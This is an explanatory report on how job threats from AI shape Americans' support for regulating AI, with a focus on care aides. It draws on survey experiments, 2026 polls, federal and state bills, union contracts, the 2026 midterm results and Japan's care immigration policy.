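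People who knew a lot about technology, however, responded strongly and as expected. Perhaps a threat changes someone's policy views only if she understands what the technology could do to her job. In that case, support for regulation could follow exposure more closely as people learn more about AI. But results for subgroups are more likely to be flukes than results for a whole sample, and people who know technology well also differ from others in education and occupation. Neither of the experiment's news items fit care work, either. Bathing a frightened client is neither repetitive work nor desk work, so an aide could reasonably have thought that neither item applied to her.

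UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an imminent threat has more effect than a distant one. They told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing human workers in many occupations, from software engineers to teachers and nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no date. Support for retraining, basic income and limits on automation hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about losing one's job, and the researchers suggest that people found it more believable than the nearer dates.

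Reading about AI may affect people less than using it. Haslberger and colleagues recruited British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 percent said they never used ChatGPT. They encouraged half to use it for three tasks that resembled office work: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The other half did the tasks without it.

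Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid that technology would take their jobs. It made them 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. But it also made them more supportive of government-funded training, which is one kind of compensation, and led them to place themselves further to the left. The argument predicts a different response to first-hand experience of a machine doing office work.

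The table gives dates and samples for four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | Sample | What respondents received | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | February–March 2019 | 5,147 workers, US and Germany | Evidence that robots had not reduced total employment | No consistent direction |
| Golin and Rauh | March–April 2022 | 4,284 workers, US | Other workers' guesses about job risk | More support for taxes and basic income after bad news |
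| Haslberger and colleagues | July 2023 | 1,041 ChatGPT account holders, Britain | Encouragement to use ChatGPT | Less support for limits on AI, more for training |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | 2,440 adults, US | A forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Almost none |

All four experiments are old by the standards of AI. The British respondents used a chatbot that could improve an email, whereas current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2024 a forecast of mass automation by 2026 sounded far-fetched to most people, and it was too early. A forecast for 2028 might have more effect today, when young people are struggling to enter exposed occupations, or less, if nearly everyone has already heard such warnings and formed an opinion. The newer studies by Lundgren and Tallberg and by Jacobs did not randomly vary what people were told about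 the threat to their jobs. The older experiments suggest only that job threat usually had a small effect on support for regulation, and its effect in late 2026 is uncertain.

### Self-interest and concern for others

Political scientists distinguish *self-interest* (judging a policy by its effect on one's own job or income) from *sociotropic concern* (judging it by its effect on the country or on other people). Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet argued in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that American voters responded more to the condition of the national economy than to their own finances. Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz (2009) found that Americans' opinions on foreign trade also depended less on their own industry or skills than on how they thought trade affected the country. If AI is like trade, workers' own exposure to AI should not predict their support for regulation well.

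People are generally gloomier about the country than about themselves. In the poll for Working Families Power, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI would cost American jobs, while 62 percent worried about its effect on themselves or people close to them. In 2019, Arntz and colleagues found that more than half of workers expected technology to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter feared for their own jobs. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, Americans were split over how AI would affect their own lives, but more expected it to harm the economy than to help it. According to Jacobs, British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, but Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite.

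These answers describe what people expect, but those expectations may not be why they support a policy. An aide may believe that AI will ruin the country and still judge a new rule by what it does for her.

Haslberger and colleagues interpret their ChatGPT results as sociotropic, meaning that people who found the tool useful expected to benefit from it but realised that others might not, and so wanted the government to help those others. This is plausible, but the researchers hadn't registered the explanation before the experiment and didn't test whether respondents were thinking about other people. Respondents who had just seen what ChatGPT could do might have wanted training for themselves. Support for training also rose only among men, by an average of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so the finding is a weak basis for predictions about a workforce made up mostly of women.

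Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, separated economic reasons from moral ones more directly. The study used a 2019 *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. Each of the 932 participants, from five countries, saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose which one in each pair to prohibit. For example, one algorithm might create jobs but collect personal data without consent, while the other respected privacy but put the respondent and people like her at high risk of unemployment. Other features included discrimination and how easily anyone could explain the algorithm's decisions.

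Randomly varying the features shows by how many percentage points each one changed the chance that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Country | High risk to respondent's job | Creates new jobs | Takes data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
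| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3* | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9* | +4* |
| India | +7 | −7* | +8 | +2* |

A threat to the respondent's job mattered in every country (in India, the figure is for a "somewhat high" risk), but it seldom had the largest effect. Germans and Britons were more eager to prohibit an algorithm that took their data than one that might take their job. The promise of new jobs cancelled most or all of the effect of the job threat, even though the new jobs would go to society as a whole and the respondent would be the one at risk of unemployment. Someone who cared only about keeping her own job should have given the threat more weight, unless she expected to get one of the new jobs.

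Ehret also found that the skill level of respondents' jobs made no difference to how strongly economic effects influenced their choices. That is evidence against the claim that exposed workers have distinctive opinions, though the samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country and came from online volunteers. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so their choices show which harms they minded most but not whether they wanted any algorithm prohibited.

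Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal meant to protect people from AI harms than one meant to promote innovation. The preference was about as strong for policing and war as for the workplace. Few respondents were soldiers or police officers, so fear for their own jobs can't explain most of the preference.

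A threat to one's job may hardly affect support for some AI policies. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story. A care aide with a secure job who believes that powerful AI could harm her children has the same reason as a programmer to want controls on its development.

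Self-interest can also mean more than pay. Jacobs asked workers how much guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but one in five would not quit even for 120 percent. Those who refused might prefer rules that keep employers from replacing them, since compensation is a poor substitute for their job. Even those who would accept their full salary might reject what governments offer, since American unemployment benefits typically replace less than half of a worker's pay and usually last at most six months.

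Jacobs found that people in service and sales jobs valued work for its own sake about as often (31 percent) as those in skilled trades (33 percent), and somewhat less often than professionals (38 percent). Manual and service workers were slightly less likely to refuse the 120 percent offer (17 percent) than white-collar workers (21 percent). The service category includes shop assistants and waiters as well as aides, so aides could still be unusually attached to their work.

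*New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, by Grant, Green and Evans at Oxford, uses surveys from Britain and the United States to examine whether support for regulation is better explained by exposure to AI at work or by worry about the nation's economy and democracy. The conference abstract gives no results.

### Opinion by group in 2026

Many Americans in every group that pollsters report are uneasy about AI. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults in late September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting American workers a high priority.

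That 64 percent is almost the same as the 63 percent in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey. But Pew counted 16 percent of respondents as "not sure". Excluding them, about 75 percent said AI was advancing too quickly (63 ÷ 84). The two polls therefore can't show whether public worry rose or fell between February and September.

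Women hold most care jobs, so differences between men's and women's views could affect care workers' average opinion. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 65 percent of both men and women thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that women were more likely than men to say the country was adopting AI too fast. Women may therefore be more worried about the pace of AI adoption without being more pessimistic about employment. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between men and women in support for regulation.

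Lundgren and Tallberg find that support for regulation rises with education and income. This would fit the argument that a threat to one's job raises support, since graduates and well-paid workers tend to have jobs that are more exposed to language models. But they also differ from other workers in many other ways. The most privileged respondents, who combined high education and income with managerial or professional jobs, wanted rules written by the government rather than by companies, but had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. Low-paid workers may therefore be less enthusiastic about regulation in general but more in favour of strict regulation.

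Working-class voters also support compensation. In the poll for Working Families Power, 84 percent favoured free training for workers displaced by AI, and 79 percent favoured forcing companies to share AI's gains through better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The least popular proposal, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69 percent support. The sponsor campaigns for policies like these, so it had an interest in finding them popular. People also find it easy to support free training when nobody mentions the cost. Golin and Rauh told respondents that more spending on training would mean less spending on other things, and found only a weak link between fear of automation and support for that spending.

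Polls contradict each other on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. Fox News found people over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say adoption was too fast, and YouGov found adults under 45 more likely than older ones to consider the pace about right. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. On jobs, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic group, but in the CBS News survey people under 30 were the least likely to expect job losses, at 57 percent compared with 70 percent of those aged 45 to 64. Young people have suffered most from the fall in hiring, so self-interest should make them clearly more worried, but the polls don't consistently show that.

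In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov found a much smaller gap a few months earlier, at 71 and 66 percent. In the CBS News survey, 78 percent of liberals and 56 percent of conservatives expected AI to reduce employment. That 22-point gap is about twice the difference in fear between office workers and manual and service workers in Jacobs' survey. Politics may therefore predict Americans' views of AI and jobs better than occupation does.

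### Do workers in exposed jobs want more regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg tested this almost directly and found no significant association between occupation and support for regulating AI. They suggest that people in all kinds of jobs worry about displacement.

Their result is less decisive than it sounds. They sorted respondents into only four occupational categories, too few to distinguish an aide from a cook. They also compared people who saw similar levels of risk in AI. If office workers want more regulation because they see AI as riskier, this comparison would remove part of the difference that the argument predicts. And respondents rated a general statement that AI requires regulation, which a worker could agree with whether she had deepfakes, weapons or her own job in mind.

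Even if every step of the argument were correct, the difference between occupations might be too small to notice. Suppose that 80 percent of workers who feel threatened support a particular rule, compared with 60 percent of those who don't. That is a larger effect than most of the experiments would suggest. With Jacobs' figures for how many people feel threatened, support in each group would be:

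White-collar workers: 0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 60 = 68 percent

Manual and service workers: 0.29 × 80 + 0.71 × 60 ≈ 66 percent

The two groups differ by about 2 points because most people in both feel safe, and many people who feel safe support the rule anyway. If only 20 percent of aides felt threatened, 64 percent of aides would support the rule. A poll with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between the groups, so it could easily miss a gap of either size.

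Even if the gap is small, a few people could still feel strongly. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job losses, including his own, were his main concern about AI. He imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Someone like him might call a politician or join a campaign, while a colleague who gave a pollster the same answer did nothing. Surveys that count only who agrees with a statement can't detect that difference.

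### The missing data on care workers

There is no good data on what care workers in particular think about AI policy, mainly because polls include too few of them. The 5.4 million direct care workers in the United States make up about 2 percent of adults, so a representative poll of 2,140 people, like AP-NORC's, would include only about 43. If 64 percent of those 43 said AI was developing too fast, the true figure for all direct care workers could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent.

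To estimate care aides' opinion to within 5 points, a pollster would need to survey nearly 400 of them, which would take a general sample of about 19,000 adults. Recruiting aides specifically, for instance through agencies or a union, would be cheaper. But union members may be more inclined than other aides to support workplace rules, and agencies don't reach people whom families hire directly. Online panels might miss aides who work long or irregular hours or don't speak English well.

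A useful survey would also need a comparison group. Aides differ from programmers in pay, education, sex and immigration status, all of which could affect their views on AI. Receptionists are a better comparison because they resemble aides in pay, education and sex. If receptionists were more afraid for their jobs but wanted the same rules as aides, that would count against the idea that a threat to one's job raises support for regulation. Asking separately about development controls, workplace rules and compensation would show whether aides who feel safe from AI still want limits on the software that schedules their visits and records their hours.

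## From public opinion to policy

An AI policy that polls well still has to be written into a law or a union contract before it takes effect. In 2026, American politicians proposed workplace rules, compensation and controls on AI development, and several cited job losses when they did. These policies would help different workers, so job losses could build support for one policy and do little for the others, depending on which jobs are lost.

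### Three kinds of policy and their bills

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress to control AI development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The definition is broad enough that lawyers could argue over whether it covers some existing models.

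The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the ban by the danger of losing control of AI and never mentions jobs. The case for other controls on AI development is partly economic. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop building AI data centres until safeguards are in place. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, these safeguards must ensure that workers benefit from AI's economic gains and that electricity prices do not rise.

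Workplace rules have made more progress in the states. The 2025 Illinois law on AI therapy lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but does not let AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapy by itself. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. A narrower Oregon law, passed the same year, bars anyone from giving software a title such as "registered nurse". Hospitals there can still use software for some of a nurse's tasks if they don't give it such a title.

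Rules that would cover workers in every occupation have done less well. California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Sara Jacobs co-introduced a bill in Congress that would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Disclosure would give researchers better data but would not prevent layoffs.

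The main compensation bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced in August with Jacobs and Representative Valerie Foushee. The announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on large AI companies that would pay for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as housing, childcare and elder care.

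Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a separate AI tax, though news stories sometimes pair her with Casar's. In a *TIME* essay quoted by Common Dreams, she called for the tax to help fund health care, education, unemployment insurance and a jobs guarantee. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists Foushee, Jacobs and Ro Khanna as Casar's cosponsors.

| Kind of policy | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
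|---|---|---|
| Development control | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress, not law |
| Workplace rule | Illinois limits on AI therapy | Law since 2025 |
| Workplace rule | California "No Robo Bosses Act" | Vetoed in 2025 |
| Compensation | AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Before Congress, no recorded votes |
| Compensation | Warren's AI tax | Proposal in an essay |

Both federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The superintelligence ban faced "long odds" under Republican control, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the odds for all of these proposals.

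### How much would the AI tax pay for?

Casar's bill would require a company to pay 2 percent of the market value of the *tokens* (units of text) its models process or 3 percent of what it earns from selling AI services, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a company earned twice that in a year and all of it counted, the tax would raise:

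3% × $32.6 billion ≈ $980 million

If each public job cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, this would fund about 16,000 jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so taxing five such companies would fund only about a ninth as many jobs as were lost. But Anthropic's revenue was more than 14 times its level a year earlier. If AI sales keep growing quickly, the tax could fund a much larger programme.

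Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, according to an op-ed on his office's website. At its starting rate, it would probably slow them very little. Suppose an employer can replace a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with AI services that cost $10,000. If the AI company passed on the whole 3 percent tax, the employer would pay $300 more and still save nearly $50,000.

The conditions on the grants may matter more to care workers than the tax. PRIA's summary lists full-time jobs of at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to what federal employees get, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Few aides now have terms like these. A home care agency without a grant might have to improve its terms or lose staff to an employer with one, which would push up aides' pay even if thousands of former clerks entered care.

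Other supporters of public jobs also propose care work. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, suggests in The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI* that the government could create public jobs if AI caused extensive and lasting displacement. He mentions health care, human services and childcare because he doubts that AI agents can do that work. Because care is hard to automate, it could become the government's first choice for employing people whose jobs were easier to automate.

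### Which losses build support for which policy?

The policy that helps a worker most depends on how AI affects her. A 50-year-old secretary who has just lost her job needs income and perhaps retraining, so she has a clear interest in compensation. A workplace rule would have helped her more a year earlier, when she still had the job.

Raising unemployment benefits would not help a graduate who never found an office job, because American benefits generally require a recent work record. Rules that make it harder to dismiss staff might even reduce her chances, because employers could respond by hiring fewer people. She would gain more from a public jobs programme, or from slower AI development if it gave employers a reason to hire beginners again. Employers have so far cut hiring more than they have dismissed people, so graduates like her may matter more politically than workers who have lost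 their jobs.

An aide whose hours depend on scheduling software has a direct interest in workplace rules, even if no machine can do her job. She also gains from compensation that pays for more care, but may gain nothing from cash payments made only to laid-off workers.

Few experiments have compared these policies directly. One exception is a 2022 study by Nicole Wu, summarised in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022). Wu found that reading about automation made Americans more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology, but on average it did not change their support for limits on trade or immigration. The Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues had similar results. Golin and Rauh did find more support for compensation, but only after very alarming news. Moderate worry may therefore increase support for restrictions first, and demand for compensation may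 grow as more people expect to need it.

### Industrial robots and the nationalist right

Workers who lose out to automation may also turn to politicians who hardly mention it. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied this in elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 (*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, 2021).

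They could not simply compare voters by their current jobs. A former machine operator who now drives a taxi may have left the factory because of robots, but his current job would make him look unaffected. So Anelli and colleagues used each voter's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs he would probably have had before robots spread. They combined this with how easy each job was to automate and how fast the voter's country was installing robots:

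vulnerability = (sum of each job's probability × its automatability) × pace of robot adoption

Suppose a man with a given background had a 40 percent chance of being a machine operator, a job with an automatability score of 0.8, and a 60 percent chance of working in other jobs, which average 0.3. His personal score would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. In a country that installs robots twice as fast, his vulnerability would be twice as high.

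People who were more vulnerable were more likely to vote for the radical right and less satisfied with their economic situation, their government and the way democracy worked. Support for the radical left also rose with vulnerability, according to Ladreit, but by much less.

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, a co-author of the 2013 automation ranking, found a similar pattern in the United States, where Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas where industry had adopted more robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. The estimate is uncertain because all three states were close, so a small error in the estimated effect would change the result. Places with many robots also tend to have many factories, which faced foreign competition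 too.

### Do workers blame the wrong cause?

Nationalist parties promise fewer immigrants and higher tariffs, neither of which would bring back a job that a robot now does. One explanation for why workers support these parties anyway is that they don't know, or don't believe, that machines are responsible for lost jobs. Colombe Ladreit, then a doctoral student at Bocconi University, tested this idea with 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022.

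All respondents read a short news story about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its staff. For a third of them, the story gave no reason. The rest read that machines would replace the workers, and half of these had first learned that a World Bank ranking placed the American government among the world's most effective. Respondents then rated six policies: retraining, financial help for displaced workers, taxes on firms, regulation of firms, tariffs, and limits on immigration.

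On average, naming machines as the cause did not measurably change any of these opinions. About three-quarters of people supported retraining and financial help when the story gave no cause. Naming automation did make people 4 percentage points more likely to say that firms were justified in replacing workers with machines, up from 36 percent. It also made them more pessimistic about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

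People who said they had once lost a job to a robot supported nationalist policies more than other respondents did. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| Story | Tariffs and immigration limits combined | Immigration limits | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs with no stated cause | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Layoffs because of machines | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Layoffs because of machines, after praise for government | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

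A gap of 0.41 would mean that the average displaced worker supports nationalist policies more strongly than about 66% of other respondents. The gap was no longer statistically significant once people knew that machines were responsible for the job losses, so Ladreit concludes that misunderstanding the cause explains part of the link between robots and nationalist votes.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Each gap is uncertain, so the fall from 0.41 to 0.20 could easily be due to chance. The fall to 0.05 is closer to the usual threshold for significance but does not reach it. Ladreit also measured which policies people supported, not whom they blamed. Respondents who said they had lost a job to automation evidently knew what had happened to them. They may have guessed that the company in the story was moving abroad, which would explain their answers without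 any confusion about their own past.

People who said they had lost a job to a foreign worker showed about as much extra support for immigration limits after the story about machines (0.26) as after the story that gave no cause (0.25). Learning the cause of someone else's layoff doesn't seem to shift opinions based on personal experience.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are probably less likely to blame something else than those who lost theirs to industrial robots. A factory worker in 2005 might never have seen the robot that replaced him, but employers in 2026 often announce that they are cutting jobs because of AI. Some will exaggerate its role, because investors tend to prefer "AI efficiency" to weak sales as an explanation. Voters could then blame AI for losses that high interest rates or over-hiring caused, the reverse of the mistake Ladreit describes.

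The nationalist right has also changed its position. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) presents Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, as unlikely allies in the backlash against AI. An office worker angry about AI can therefore find a nationalist who wants to restrict the technology itself, an option few factory workers had.

### Would office workers react differently?

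Educated workers are more likely to vote. In the 2020 presidential election, about 78 percent of American citizens with a bachelor's degree voted, compared with about 56 percent of those whose education ended with high school, according to the Census Bureau. If AI displaced 100,000 people from each group and their voting habits didn't change, the college graduates would cast about 22,000 more votes. Many college graduates also know how to write to a legislator or interest a journalist, and some may have worked for a newspaper or in a legislator's office.

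They are not always better organised at work, however. About a third of American teachers and librarians belong to unions, but only one or two in a hundred finance workers do. Most of the clerks, analysts and programmers whose jobs are exposed to language models have no union to bargain over AI for them. They would have to rely on elections and professional bodies, as the therapists in Illinois did.

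Displaced graduates may also want different policies. In Ladreit's experiment, reading that machines had caused the layoffs raised support for taxing firms among people without a degree and lowered it among graduates. The graduates may have imagined themselves as the firm's managers or shareholders. That would be harder after losing a job to software, so the result is a poor guide to how graduates would react to being laid off because of AI.

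Some office workers could turn to right-wing populists, as factory workers have. Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) tracked individuals in three rich democracies and found that routine workers, including clerks, did so when they felt they were losing social status, and that actual poverty mattered less. This could apply to a receptionist who keeps her job but whose duties shrink and whose pay falls behind her friends'. Governments can compensate her for lost income more easily than for lost status, so even a generous benefit might not win back her vote.

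### Division or alliance?

Care and service workers could plausibly respond in two ways when AI takes office jobs. One is to split politically from office workers. Aides, cleaners and cooks may benefit from cheaper legal advice, tax help or tutoring, and see little reason to protect the people who used to charge them for it. They may also resent help for people who earned more than they do. If a programme replaced half of a lost salary, a programmer who had earned $120,000 would get $60,000, about $24,000 more than the median aide earns for a full year of work. Caps on existing unemployment benefits prevent payments this large, but displaced professionals could campaign to raise them.

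A jobs programme could cause resentment too. Suppose a former clerk takes a care job that Casar's tax pays for, with health insurance and paid leave. An experienced aide from an ordinary agency might work in the same apartment building and get neither benefit. The aide would probably object less if she could apply for the new job too.

The other prediction is that shared insecurity will unite the two groups. Many households include both kinds of worker. Aides also face more competition for jobs when clerks are out of work, and both groups may want the same limits on software that manages staff.

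Union demands are a partial test, because unions must choose which ones are worth a strike or a smaller pay rise. The table compares agreements for hotel workers (UNITE HERE and its Las Vegas affiliate, the Culinary Workers Union), University of California nurses (California Nurses Association) and Minnesota home care workers (Service Employees International Union, or SEIU).

| Workers | Agreement | Main relevant terms |
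|---|---|---|
| Marriott hotel staff in several cities | 2018 | 165 days' notice of new technology, and retraining |
| About 40,000 Las Vegas casino and hotel staff | 2023 | $2,000 in severance per year worked if technology eliminates the job; training; limits on tracking |
| University of California nurses | 2025 | A role for nurses in choosing, designing and testing new technology, including AI |
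| Minnesota home care workers in state-funded programmes | 2023 | Minimum pay raised from $15.25 to $20 an hour by 2025 |

None of these unions won a ban on new machines, but the hotel unions won workplace rules and compensation. A Las Vegas housekeeper with 12 years' service would get $24,000 if she lost her job to a machine. That is about eight months' pay for the median American housekeeper, but fewer months' pay for her because union hotels in Las Vegas pay more. The payment also raises the hotel's cost of replacing her. If a cleaning robot saved the hotel $8,000 a year, the severance alone would use up three years of savings.

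The nurses bargained for influence over technology, which suits workers whose employers are more likely to change their jobs than eliminate them. Nurses who help test a program that predicts which patients will get worse can object before hospitals start using it to overrule their judgement. Hotel housekeepers have less to gain from helping test technology and more reason to want severance.

Minnesota's home care workers focused mostly on pay, which the state sets through its care budget. At $15.25 an hour, their pay was a more urgent problem for them than robots.

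Each group bargained over the risk its own members faced, which fits either prediction. Political endorsements are more informative because they show which workers unions will help outside a single workplace. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees both back Casar's tax, according to his office. The teachers' union also represents nurses. The public employees' union represents government clerks as well as many home care and childcare workers, so leaders who favored one group would have to justify that to the other.

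Workers in different occupations have also supported each other on picket lines. In the summer of 2023, Hollywood writers and Los Angeles hotel workers were on strike at the same time and joined each other's protests. The writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI-written text as a writer's work. The hotel workers were mostly striking over pay and housing costs. Their alliance didn't depend on a shared grievance about technology, though it also didn't require much of either group.

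A sharper conflict could arise within health care. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, has warned that hospitals could use AI to shift nurses' work to cheaper staff with less training. The same change might give aides and nursing assistants more responsibility and better pay. If software could guide assistants through a task that only nurses do now, a rule protecting nurses' work would block that path to promotion.

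So far, unions have acted more like care and office workers are allies than rivals, but endorsing a tax on AI companies is easy because no union member pays it. The alliance will be harder to maintain when a state with falling tax revenue has to choose between retraining office workers and funding home care. Union leaders' positions are also weak evidence of what the many aides and office workers who have never joined a union think.

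### Jobs, bills and data centres in the 2026 midterms

AI was a major campaign issue in US elections for the first time in November 2026. Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies. It names three AI issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on: job losses, rising utility bills that voters linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots.

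Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll shortly before the vote, fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. Hashim and colleagues also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. But *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also emphasises that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

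These results can all be true because the polls asked different questions. The *Times* asked people to name one issue in their own words, so a voter who cared about AI but cared more about prices would have said "the economy". The exit poll asked about AI and data centres by name and let voters call several issues major. Naming an issue reminds people of it, so the 56 percent figure probably overstates how many had AI in mind as they voted. The 0.5 percent figure understates that number, because a worker who feared losing her job to AI may well have answered "jobs".

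Direct votes on data centres are better evidence than either poll. Forty of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry, according to Gage. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, describes them as measures to halt, delay or ban data centres, though at least one, in Perry, Ohio, limited what companies seeking tax breaks could do. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. A result of 40 to 1 is too lopsided to be explained by local measures attracting voters who already object to a particular project.

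Candidates seem to have reached the same conclusion about what worked. Merchant quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. The party's House campaign committee published suggested messages on AI for its key races, which focused on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres.

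No ballot measure or exit poll isolates the effect of job losses in the same way. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. The two accounts are compatible if AI added to existing worries about jobs, corruption and the cost of living. But the Democrats' wins in Kansas and South Carolina suggest that they had many advantages, and nobody has shown how many of their votes were due to AI.

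Data centres may have been a better campaign issue than jobs because they affect people in every occupation. An aide may feel safe from automation, but she still pays for electricity. If data centres added $20 a month to her bill, she would have to work more than an hour at $17 an hour to cover it. She can also see a data centre being built and vote to stop it, while a job that a local company decided not to advertise is much harder to notice.

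The new Congress may therefore act on AI without doing much about displacement. Hashim expects a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, all of which are development controls. With 55 Senate seats, Democrats would need five Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, because Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

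Compensation could divide the Democrats more than safety testing does. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that Democrats will disagree over AI policy because they won in very different places. It also argues that voters will judge the party in 2028 by whether its policies affect daily life. A law on testing advanced models could prevent a disaster without making an unemployed graduate or an underpaid aide feel better off. If hiring keeps falling, Democrats will have a stronger reason to return to Casar's jobs programme.

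### Robots and migrants in Japan

In Japan, the politics of care automation is closely tied to immigration. The country needs hundreds of thousands more care workers. It can recruit them abroad, pay more to attract Japanese workers, or try to use machines instead. Each option is politically difficult. Everyone aged 40 or over pays into the public insurance scheme that funds long-term care, so higher wages mean higher premiums or taxes for most voters.

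Japan's government has mostly combined robots with immigration. It created a new work visa in 2019 that covers care, and in 2024 it planned to admit up to 135,000 care workers under it over five years. In 2025 it began letting these workers visit clients at home. That summer Sanseito, a nationalist party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house of parliament after campaigning against the growing number of foreigners.

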